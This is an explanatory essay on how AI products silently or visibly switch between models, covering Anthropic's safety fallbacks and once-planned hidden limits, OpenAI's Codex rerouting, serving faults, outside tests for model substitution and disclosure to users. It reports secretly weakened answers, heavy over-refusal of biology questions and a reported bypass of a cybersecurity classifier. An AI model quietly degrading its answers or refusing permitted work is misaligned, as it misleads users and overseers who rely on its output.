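### Whether hiding the limits could be justified

Anthropic hid the limits so that it could aim them more narrowly and catch fewer harmless requests. Mowshowitz explains the logic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card. When the switch is visible, people can see exactly which requests set off the classifier, including people who want to evade it. To stay effective, a visible check therefore has to cover a wider range of requests than a hidden one, so it flags more innocent people. Anthropic seemed to accept that visibility had this effect, since it warned when it reversed the policy that users might see more false positives.

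The reasoning is sound but covers only the requests that the classifier flags. Once people know that hidden limits exist, anyone doing related work has to wonder whether a poor answer is an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one. Mowshowitz suggests comparing hidden limits that affect 0.03% of requests, but make people worry about 3%, with a visible switch that affects 0.3%. On those made-up figures, hiding the limits is worse if the worry harms a user more than about 9% as much as a fallback does ((0.3 − 0.03) ÷ 3 = 0.09). This assumes that a secretly weakened answer is no worse than an openly weaker one, which is generous to Anthropic.

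For someone flagged by mistake, the secret version is probably much worse. Suppose a doctoral student's training program keeps crashing. If the student sees a notice that Opus is answering, they can ask a colleague or try another company's model. If Fable gives a poor diagnosis without a notice, the student may spend a week fixing the wrong part of the program because they trust the advice of the best model available.

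Hiding the limits would also have made them harder to improve. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its checks, but users can't report blocks they don't know about. Mowshowitz noticed many people insisting online that the true rate must be far above 0.03%, a claim they couldn't verify and Anthropic couldn't easily disprove.

Announcing the policy in the system card also reduced its benefit. A rival laboratory was more likely than most users to read a long technical document closely, and would then have known to distrust Fable's advice on these subjects. Not announcing the policy would have hidden it better but deceived everyone. The announcement at least allowed Willison and others to object.

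Mowshowitz argues in partial defence that every AI company already trains its models to suppress some kinds of answer in ways users can't see. That is true, but training affects everyone who uses a model, so outsiders can test for it and compare results. With a hidden classifier, one person can get a worse answer than another would get to a similar question.

Anthropic was right to change its mind, and later evidence suggests that openness did less harm than it had feared. By September, it listed advanced AI development among the categories with the fewest false positives. This isn't conclusive, because one Anthropic page refers to low rates and another to low volumes, and volumes could be low because few people do this kind of work. But the check evidently didn't have to become as broad as the cybersecurity checks, even though everyone could see it.

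### Stricter on code, looser on biology

Users had little time to try the corrected version. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and the model returned the next day.

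It came back with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the original safeguards, and SecurityBrief US reports that the new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* adds that government researchers had tested both versions and confirmed the figure. The new classifier also produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure corresponds to *c* in the formula, but only for this one technique, and it doesn't measure how many ordinary programmers the classifier sent to Opus.

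Biology safeguards moved in the opposite direction in August. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It had set a wide safety margin around dangerous subjects, so the classifier stopped many requests that were very likely harmless. In June, a question about three common medicines could easily have been one of them.

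This is difficult partly because good and bad uses of biology can look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, an older relative of ramipril, by isolating poisons in snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic worries that people with bad intentions can present their work as ordinary research of this kind.

To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly stay with Fable, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug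 design still go to Opus.

If the kinds of request stayed the same, roughly 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now lets Fable answer. This is the closest we have to a measurement of the problem in the arithmetic above, and it supports the same conclusion. Not all of the remaining 15 are dangerous, because Anthropic kept some safety margin. The company says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it doesn't say how many the classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from a more lenient threshold.

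### What the published rates measure

Anthropic's figures are easy to misread because each is a share of something different.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with Fable 5 at launch | All visible fallbacks |
| About 0.03% | Traffic | Hidden limits on AI development (estimate) |
| Under 0.1% | Organisations | The organisations where most of that traffic would be |
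| About 85% fewer | Earlier biology fallbacks | The August update |

The 5% is a share of sessions, each of which can contain many requests, though even Mowshowitz, who read the system card closely, treated it as a share of queries. If every session had ten requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.5% of requests were flagged. With 50 requests per session, it would be about 0.1%. These estimates are rough because real flags come in clusters, since flagged text stays in the conversation and some people ask about security all day.

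The share of messages that Opus answered would be higher than the share flagged, because the picker stays on Opus after a flag. In the ten-request example, the switch happens about halfway through a session on average. If nobody switches back, Opus answers nearly 3% of all messages, more than five times the share flagged. The 5%, 0.5% and 3% figures would all correctly describe the same events.

If traffic means requests, which Anthropic didn't specify, the 0.03% for the hidden limits should be compared with 0.5%, not with the 5% for visible fallbacks. That makes the hidden limits about 17 times rarer, rather than about 170 times. They were still much rarer overall, but not for the organisations affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and those sent an average amount, the limits would have affected 30% of their traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI laboratories probably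 use Claude more than most organisations do, which would make the share lower.

How much the 85% cut lowers the 5% total depends on biology's share of that total, which Anthropic hasn't published. If biology accounted for four of the five percentage points at launch, the update would cut the total to about 1.6% of sessions. If it accounted for only one, the total would fall to about 4.2%. The stricter cybersecurity check had also raised the total by an unknown amount between launch and the update. The launch figure is therefore out of date, and there doesn't seem to be a newer one. For an individual, the subject matters more than the average. A novelist may never see a fallback, while Anthropic tells people doing even routine security work to expect many. Anyone testing Fable on frequently flagged subjects may be measuring Opus instead.

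### How OpenAI's Codex did it

OpenAI had a similar problem four months before Fable 5. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks, so it treated the model as if it were. It disclosed in the system card that it would send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which turned out to be GPT-5.2.

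Codex didn't tell users when this happened. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes how a Pro subscriber noticed on 12 February that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. This is one person's account, but a model name in a log is far better evidence than a feeling that answers have got worse. Fable's hidden limits wouldn't have shown up in such a log, because the model's name never changed.

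According to a message quoted in an OpenAI forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI planned to add notices throughout Codex to tell users about the rerouting and how to verify themselves. So it had started switching people before it had built a way to tell them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have argued that secrecy was useful, as Anthropic did in June, so the missing notice looks more like an unfinished feature than a policy, though a user whose work suddenly got slower wouldn't have noticed the difference.

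A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter said that a bug had mistakenly flagged some of those users' accounts for cyber abuse, and that OpenAI had since fixed it. Another commenter called it stealing to charge for one model and supply another. That is too strong if the subscription's terms allow for safety measures, but the complaint would have been much weaker if the product had shown which model was answering.

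Claude's fallback is mostly based on one request and the conversation around it, whereas OpenAI also keeps a record of risky activity on each account and can restrict the account. This can be more accurate, because repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, which may be a mistake. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 0.5%, a harmless user who sends 200 requests has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, but less than a 0.5% chance of being flagged five or more times.

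For people who work in security, flags aren't independent of one another. Someone paid to test a bank's defences asks questions all day that look like an attacker's, so flags accumulate on their account's record. Misjudging the account then does more harm than misjudging one message, because it can also affect their harmless work.

### Letting some people prove who they are

Closer analysis of the message can't settle such cases, because an attacker and a defender may write the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from someone who plans to fix them or someone who plans to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledged that, while it adjusted its monitors, they might affect legitimate developers. It let people verify their identity to keep using the stronger model.

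Verification adds information that the message doesn't contain. If dangerous requests are ten times rarer among verified professionals than among all users, a flag on a professional's request is even more likely to be wrong, and the company can reasonably respond less strictly. Verification didn't work smoothly at first, and for the Hacker News user who had found GPT-5.2 in the logs, the rerouting came back some time after he or she completed it.

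Individuals in the programme now also need extra account security and a physical security key, and OpenAI can withdraw approval if they remove either. This is a reasonable precaution, since a stolen account with special access would be valuable to a criminal, but it means more work for volunteers who maintain small free software projects.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex are no longer available in Codex to ChatGPT subscribers, according to another forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, so that switch no longer happens. For developers using OpenAI's API, *Cybersecurity checks* now describes a stricter response. Suspicious activity above a certain level can lead to an error message and a temporary loss of access to OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models. If a company hasn't given OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, one user's activity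 can cause the whole company to lose access. The page mentions a seven-day period and lets people appeal to get access back sooner.

Users can't mistake an error for an answer from the chosen model. But an error leaves a wrongly flagged customer with nothing from that model until the restriction ends, whereas a visible fallback would let the work continue at a lower standard. A security team in the middle of an attack would probably benefit more from a weaker model right away than from a successful appeal days later.

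Anthropic also runs verification programmes for defensive cybersecurity and the life sciences, and has begun using signs of how trustworthy an account is to reduce false positives on Opus. The programmes don't cover every model. In late 2026 the cybersecurity programme included Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5, so a verified defender had to choose between the newer model and looser checks. The life sciences programme is for research organisations, so a nursing student with a question about nerve toxins has no organisation to apply through and will have to use Opus instead.

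## Checking from outside which model answered

The Codex subscriber discovered the switch to GPT-5.2 by reading logs. People using a chat app usually have only the answer and perhaps a label, both of which come from the company they are trying to check. Researchers have developed several outside tests, which work well when a company has completely replaced a model with a very different one, but much less well when it has used another model for only a few answers in a hundred, or kept the model and reduced its reasoning.

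### Asking the model

The simplest check, asking the model what it is, is almost useless. A model learns from text written before its release, which mentions older models far more often than the new one, so it may give an older model's name unless its training or instructions supply the right one.

In a forum thread called *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a user of the programming tool Cursor selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the chat on Cursor's help pages and asked for its knowledge cutoff date. The answer suggested the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the user accused Cursor of quietly downgrading people. Cursor denied it and said it forwards each request to the model the user selected. Another user then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same kind of question through Anthropic's API, without using Cursor, and it also called itself Sonnet 3.5. This removes the evidence for the accusation,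 though it doesn't prove that Cursor never substitutes a model.

Similar complaints keep appearing. In *Billing Issue*, the Cursor user kotochern objected to paying for Claude 4 Sonnet while apparently getting 3.5. Cursor replied that it had checked several times and found no routing fault. In *Paying $250/month for Ultra*, a subscriber to Google's $250-a-month plan made the same complaint because replies from Claude Opus 4.6 gave the model's name as Sonnet.

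Chat apps can do better, because the company can put the model's name in the instructions that precede the user's message. This is presumably why Nick Turley could tell ChatGPT users to ask which model was active. The answer is then only as reliable as the instructions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from other developers instructions that identified them as Meta's LLaMA, and the models then gave their correct identity much less often. Even without false instructions, the answers usually included only a family name and a developer. Answers about details such as the model's size were right less than 5% of the time. So asking can't distinguish a large model from a small one in the same family, and swapping one for the other would save a company money and be the hardest swap to notice.

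### What metadata and logs can prove

An unexpected model name in a log is good evidence of a switch, because a company has no obvious reason to make one up. Finding the expected name is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the company writes the log and the answers can get worse under the same name, as with Fable's hidden limits.

OpenAI's API can return a code called a system fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. If a name always led to one configuration, each name should have returned only one code. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes, and even the most consistent name, a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name, returned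 37. Its most common code appeared on only 18.8% of requests.

OpenAI almost certainly didn't change the model 223 times. A new code is poor evidence of a new model, because the code can also change with the hardware and software that run the model, and OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what it means. The general name GPT-4o did share 121 codes with the version dated August 2024, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the name led to that version. But OpenAI now describes the code as outdated and has left it out of its newer API.

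Token counts have similar problems. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the counts returned with each response can show that two services run related models. The method worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it. On new examples, it had enough data to judge only half of the pairs, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among those.

### Faults and switches that nobody announced

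In August 2025, Claude users began reporting broken code and inconsistent answers, and some suspected Anthropic of throttling the service or quietly changing its models. The company traced the problems to three separate faults, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first, an error related to the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The second was a server misconfiguration that corrupted output from Sonnet 4 and two Opus models. The third, a hidden error in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

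The routing fault peaked on 31 August, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour. If every request in that hour had the same independent chance of being affected, someone who sent ten had an 83% chance of the fault affecting at least one. The share was much lower over the whole period. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), refers to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September, with more affected from 29 August.

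The first fault lasted a month. Anthropic had spotted part of the problem sooner, as Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) mentions an earlier notice about faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. But the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's checks missed the faults at first, and the company found them only after many users had complained. The programmer Mike Hearn thought Anthropic relied too heavily on broad measures of quality and seemed to lack small automatic tests of individual parts. His criticism looks fair, because the following spring the company's tests also failed to catch three changes to Claude Code.

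Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Its explanation is detailed and fits the uneven pattern of complaints, though outsiders couldn't inspect the servers. There is no sign in it that a different model answered, so correctly labeling each reply with the model's name wouldn't have helped the users who got bad replies.

The evidence about Perplexity is weaker. Subscribers who paid for premium models noticed worse answers and accused the company of secretly using cheaper models. This complaint is separate from the one about Perplexity returning people to Auto. *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, a blog post by remio, another AI company, reports that Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, attributed the problem to a bug. Another remio post says that users monitored the traffic between their browsers and Perplexity's servers and found that it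 often named Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, when they had selected Claude Sonnet. One of them built a browser extension to detect the mismatches.

If the description is accurate, this is much better evidence than asking a model its name. It still doesn't show why the mismatch occurred, because Srinivas's explanation and the accusation would produce the same traffic. A faulty fallback rule could easily favour the cheaper model every time, since companies usually choose a cheaper model as the fallback, although some users argued that a genuine bug wouldn't do this.

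Outages can also lead to unannounced switches. On 20 July 2026, the supplier that ran GPT-5.3-Codex for GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, began returning errors, and some users' answers failed or stopped partway. GitHub wrote in *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) that traffic was "being automatically rerouted" during the incident, which lasted about two and a half hours. It didn't say whether the traffic went to another supplier running the same model, which users would probably want, or to a different model.

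| Case | Confirmed | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Three faults made some answers worse, and one sent requests to the wrong servers | That Anthropic did it to save capacity, which it denies |
| Perplexity | Srinivas blamed a bug, according to remio | That the company swapped models to save money |
| Cursor | Models gave the wrong names for themselves | That Cursor used older models, which it denies |
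| GitHub Copilot, July 2026 | GitHub rerouted traffic during an outage | Whether another model answered |

### Looking for a drop in benchmark scores

If a company substitutes a weaker model, its answers should score lower on a test. Suppose that the promised model gets 85% of questions right, the substitute gets 65%, and the substitute answers a fifth of the questions. The expected score is

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 65% = 81%.

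The drop is only four points, and a short test could produce that by luck. A tester can decide in advance to accept a 5% risk of accusing an honest company (the significance level) and to aim for an 80% chance of detecting the substitution if it is real (the power of the test). The number of questions needed is then

(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.81 × 0.19))² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 660.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The number of questions needed depends heavily on how many answers the company substitutes.

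| Share of answers substituted | Expected score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | About 30 |
| A fifth | 81% | About 660 |
| A tenth | 83% | About 2,600 |

Halving the share of substituted answers roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. These figures also assume that the tester knows the promised model's true score. If the tester has to measure that score with a separate, equally large set of questions, detecting the four-point drop takes about 1,400 questions for each model. Someone who uses ChatGPT ten times a day would need months to ask that many, and would have to know all the right answers.

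Some substitutions hardly change a model's test score. A company can save money by serving a quantised model, a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely. Cai and colleagues found that the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and a compressed copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest company could also recognise questions from well-known tests and send only those to the real model. A clear drop in the score doesn't prove that the model was substituted, since a server fault or a lower reasoning setting could also cause it.

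### Comparing two sets of answers

A tester doesn't have to know the right answers if they have a copy of the promised model that they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same 25 prompts to the trusted copy and to the service under test, about ten times each. A model's answers vary by chance, so a single difference means nothing. The test instead asks whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do. It compares answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculates

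average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the service at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the same model had written both sets, the result would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be luck, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets at random many times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, luck is an unlikely explanation.

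The method detected complete swaps between models in every trial, except for close relatives in the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested, for less than a dollar each, 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from Meta's original release. A compressed copy, a hidden watermark or a badly implemented setting could also cause a difference, so the 11 companies weren't necessarily cheating. But some of the 11 were further from the original than a different model would have been.

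Partial substitution is much harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues mixed in answers from a compressed copy, the test did no better than chance once the copy's share fell to a fifth. They also trained a program to recognise a model by its writing style. Earlier work had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but on compressed copies the program was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

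*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual odd answers instead of comparing averages. The tester uses a copy of the promised model to calculate how improbable each answer would be from that model. Honest companies choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, which tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first corrects for this. It then counts the answers that still look very improbable and compares that count with what honest settings normally produce.

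With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, API-TAIL detected a substitution rate of 10% at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. It wrongly flagged the 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. Two older methods, including Gao and colleagues', never detected the same rate in the main comparison. But with ordinary user settings, API-TAIL detected a previous version of the Qwen model 69% of the time when one supplier ran it, and never when the developer's own platform did.

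This method requires a full copy of the promised model, so it works only for models that anyone can download. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with the official service's. This helps someone who suspects the reseller, but not someone who suspects OpenAI or Anthropic, because there is no independent copy of their models to compare with.

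Such a user can only compare the company's current answers with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this using the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens it wrote. These probabilities are very sensitive to changes, but a tester can use them only if the company provides them. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI gave developers the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic gave none. This method can show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the answers are now worse.

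### Fingerprint questions

A fingerprint test uses questions chosen because models answer them differently. A program trained on known models then picks the closest match. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced this approach. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it can distinguish 42 versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used LLMmap to test unofficial resellers, which sell access to models in countries where the official service isn't available. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 (46%) matched a different model from the one on sale. One reseller's GPT-4o mini, for example, looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. On services where the researchers knew the true model, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false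 alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 would be expected to fail by mistake.

The identity of the substitute is less certain. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small and fairly old model. Yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, and a model that small could hardly do so well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tests. A simpler explanation is that the true model may not have been on the program's list of known models, so the program, which has to choose from that list, picked the nearest one.

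Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% on the official service. Zhang and colleagues think the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced, without telling customers. They couldn't confirm this, and a fingerprint test can't detect it. If they're right, someone who asked about ibuprofen, ramipril and a water tablet would get the right model with far too little reasoning.

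### Proof from the hardware

The strongest method needs the company's cooperation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't alter unnoticed. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and model loaded there and signs a report containing it, called an attestation. Changing the model or its settings would change the report. If the company also signs each answer with a key tied to that report, a customer can check that the answer came from the stated configuration.

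Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a small Llama model. With 64 requests at once, the protected system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second, and users waited 16% longer for the first token. That slowdown seems acceptable, but a large model spread over many processors could be harder to protect. The company would also have to publish enough about its software for outsiders to interpret the attestation measurements, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that the method fails if the company controls the whole attestation system.

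Attestation proves which software and model ran, but not that they worked well. If Anthropic had attested the software that ran Haiku 3.5 in August 2025, the signature would have been valid even though the answers were wrong, because the error was in the software itself. Attestation would be very useful against deliberate substitution, but companies would still need ordinary quality tests.

### How fallback affected tests of Fable 5

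When Claude Fable 5 came out, even professional testers had trouble telling whether they were measuring it or its fallback, Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers who wanted to separate the two models' work had to search the logs.

Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its tests with the fallback on, and Opus 4.8 answered in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. That share was higher than Anthropic's figure for ordinary sessions, partly because the tests contained more science than most people's conversations do. Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9, which includes the answers from Opus 4.8.

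Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, depended heavily on how Vals AI, another testing firm, counted refusals. Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5 refused so many questions about biology and security. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The difference, about 38% of the questions, is the share that Opus got right after Fable refused them. Opus therefore gave about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score.

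On the firm's main index, the two methods gave almost the same score, 75.14% and 74.92%. An overall score can therefore hide a fallback that dominates one subject.

Later models had the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, a test of keeping computer systems running. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when those 195 tasks were counted as failures. Those percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and the fallback-assisted attempts solved 32 of 195 (16%).

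| How to score Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench | Result |
|---|---|
| All tasks, with fallback | 23% |
| All tasks, with fallback counted as failure | 11% |
| Only the tasks without fallback | 42% |

The first result is the best guide for customers who will use the product with its fallback on, and the second for those who will leave it off. The third comes closest to measuring the model itself, but the tasks that didn't trigger the safety checks may also have been easier, so 42% may overstate the model's performance on the full set.

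Testing a model is different from testing a product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two newest models as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Someone studying how much AI could help a biologist or an attacker needs to test Mythos, while a person deciding whether to buy a Fable subscription needs to know how Fable performs with its safeguards on. A product score also goes out of date faster, because the company can change the safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August, so the 55.56% for Fable 5 would probably be higher if Vals AI repeated the test.

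For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. That doesn't necessarily mean fallback was half as common as with Fable 5, where it occurred on 8% of tasks, because a fallback model may write only the last part of an answer. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that on most of its tests Fable 5.1 usually refused after starting the analysis. In a typical case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. With a fallback, two models would share the work on such a task, so the result couldn't be attributed to either one alone.

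Testers have begun to label their results more carefully. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels the version it tested "Max, Default Fallback", so readers can see the effort level and that another model may have done some of the work. It would also be useful to report how much of the work the other model did.

### Medical studies that tested "ChatGPT"

Many medical researchers have tested a product but written as if they had tested a model. If a study reports only that it put 100 questions to ChatGPT, readers can't tell which model answered. At GPT-5's launch, ChatGPT's router chose between a fast model, which scored 25.5% on difficult health conversations, and a reasoning model, which scored 46.2%. If the router had sent a fifth of such questions to the reasoning model, the expected score would have been about 30%; if it had sent three-fifths, about 38%. Two hospitals could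 have tested ChatGPT in the same week and accurately reported these different scores.

Most published studies don't give enough detail to identify which model answered. Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies and found that 136 gave too little information to identify the model version. Only 54 gave the date when the researchers asked their questions. Without that date, a reader can't use the company's release notes to work out which model was the default.

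Reporting guidelines now call for much more detail. The 2025 CHART guideline for studies of chatbot health advice calls for authors to report the model's name and version, when it was released or last updated, how they accessed it, and when they asked their questions. They should also report whether they started a new chat for each question, because earlier messages can change an answer. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a 2024 checklist for medical studies of language models, also covers how researchers handled random variation, including how many times they asked each question.

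Zhang and colleagues found unofficial resellers of AI models in the code behind 187 research papers in various fields. A medical team that bought Gemini 2.5 Flash from one of the resellers they tested could have reported a score of 37% for a model that scores 84% when accessed through Google. They recommend recording the full web address of the service, the price tier and the date, keeping every raw response, and repeating a short identity check during the study, because a reseller can change the model at any time.

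A model name and a date aren't enough to describe a test of a product that changes models between messages. Researchers should also report the subscription plan, the mode, the reasoning effort and the model label shown with each answer, if there is one. To test how well a particular model answers, they should use the official API with a fixed version and no fallback. A study of what patients get should instead use the ordinary app at its default setting, and report the result as a finding about that app on those dates.

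## What users are told, and what the law requires

Researchers can record an answer's model label only if the product shows one. Companies differ widely in how much they tell users about a switch between models, and the law leaves most of these disclosure decisions to them.

### From a line in the terms to a right to refuse

At a minimum, a company can state in its terms or on a help page that the model may change. It can also label each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, which helps users who look for it. A notice at the moment of the switch also reaches users who weren't looking, and it can give the reason, such as a usage limit or a flagged topic. The company can also let users refuse the switch, for instance by pausing the conversation.

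Suppose the person asking about ibuprofen, ramipril and a water tablet has used up an allowance, and a smaller model answers. A line in the terms doesn't help them at that moment. A label helps only if they see it and know the name refers to a weaker model. If a notice gives the reason for the switch, they know that rewording the question won't bring the better model back, though it might after a false positive. If they can refuse the smaller model, they can wait until the evening or ask a pharmacist instead.

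### What the main products showed in late 2026

Claude's apps offer all of this for safety fallbacks, and a help page lists the possible reasons. Anthropic uses the same system in nine products, including the website and Claude Code. The system doesn't cover changes to the default effort level, such as the one that annoyed Claude Code users in the spring.

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users less. When a subscriber reaches a Thinking limit, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". In August 2025, users could see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button. OpenAI has since simplified the menu for repeating an answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*, and OpenAI's main help page on models doesn't mention a label showing which model answered.

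Help pages can also be out of date, and few people read the release notes that announce changes. On 7 October, OpenAI's release notes announced that Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna, but its help page on models still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them. A free user who reads both can't tell which model they have. Later that month, the release notes mentioned that a default setting for Work might change for some subscribers, from GPT-6.1 Sol at Light to GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium, so both the model and the effort level would be different.

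| Product and event | Label on the answer | Notice at the time | Way to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, safety fallback | Yes | Yes | A setting that pauses the chat |
| ChatGPT, Thinking limit reached | None described | Reset time, if available | Wait for the reset |
| ChatGPT Business, reasoning added to Instant | None described | None described | A setting |
| Gemini, limit reached (April 2026) | None described | Yes | Wait, or pay for more |
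| GitHub Copilot, Auto | Yes | None described | Choose a model by hand |

In April, Google said that the Gemini app would warn users as they approached a limit and tell them when it would reset, early enough for them to save their remaining Pro prompts for a hard question. But it also warned on the same page that the limits "may change without notice".

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, is the most consistent in showing users which model answered. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, users of its automatic mode can see the model behind every response. Its name appears when they hover over a response in the chat, in the terminal, and at the end of a longer task. GitHub also gives paying customers 10% off model costs for using this mode.

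Products that other companies build on these models can be less open with their customers. Pickaxe's *See when a fallback model answered* announces a "Fallback" badge, but only for the person who built the agent. Pickaxe presents it as an advantage that the agent's users don't notice a supplier's outage. A user asked in a forum post about Google's programming tool Antigravity, *How can we verify which model Antigravity actually used*, for something closer to Claude's approach, with a model name on every answer and a banner giving the reason for any fallback.

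### Whether labels and notices work

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice the model's name on a chat answer, so the evidence has to come from other products and other kinds of automation.

Hardly anyone reads terms of service. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network. Its terms took at least 15 minutes to read, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed clauses including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

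Even trained people overlook labels. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). The cockpit displays the autopilot's mode, but the pilots often failed to notice when the mode changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the display without working out what the new mode meant for the flight. Most chat users likewise can't tell from a name like "GPT-5.6 Luna" what to do differently.

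Notices are harder to miss at first, but people soon stop paying attention to them. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed computer security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention better.

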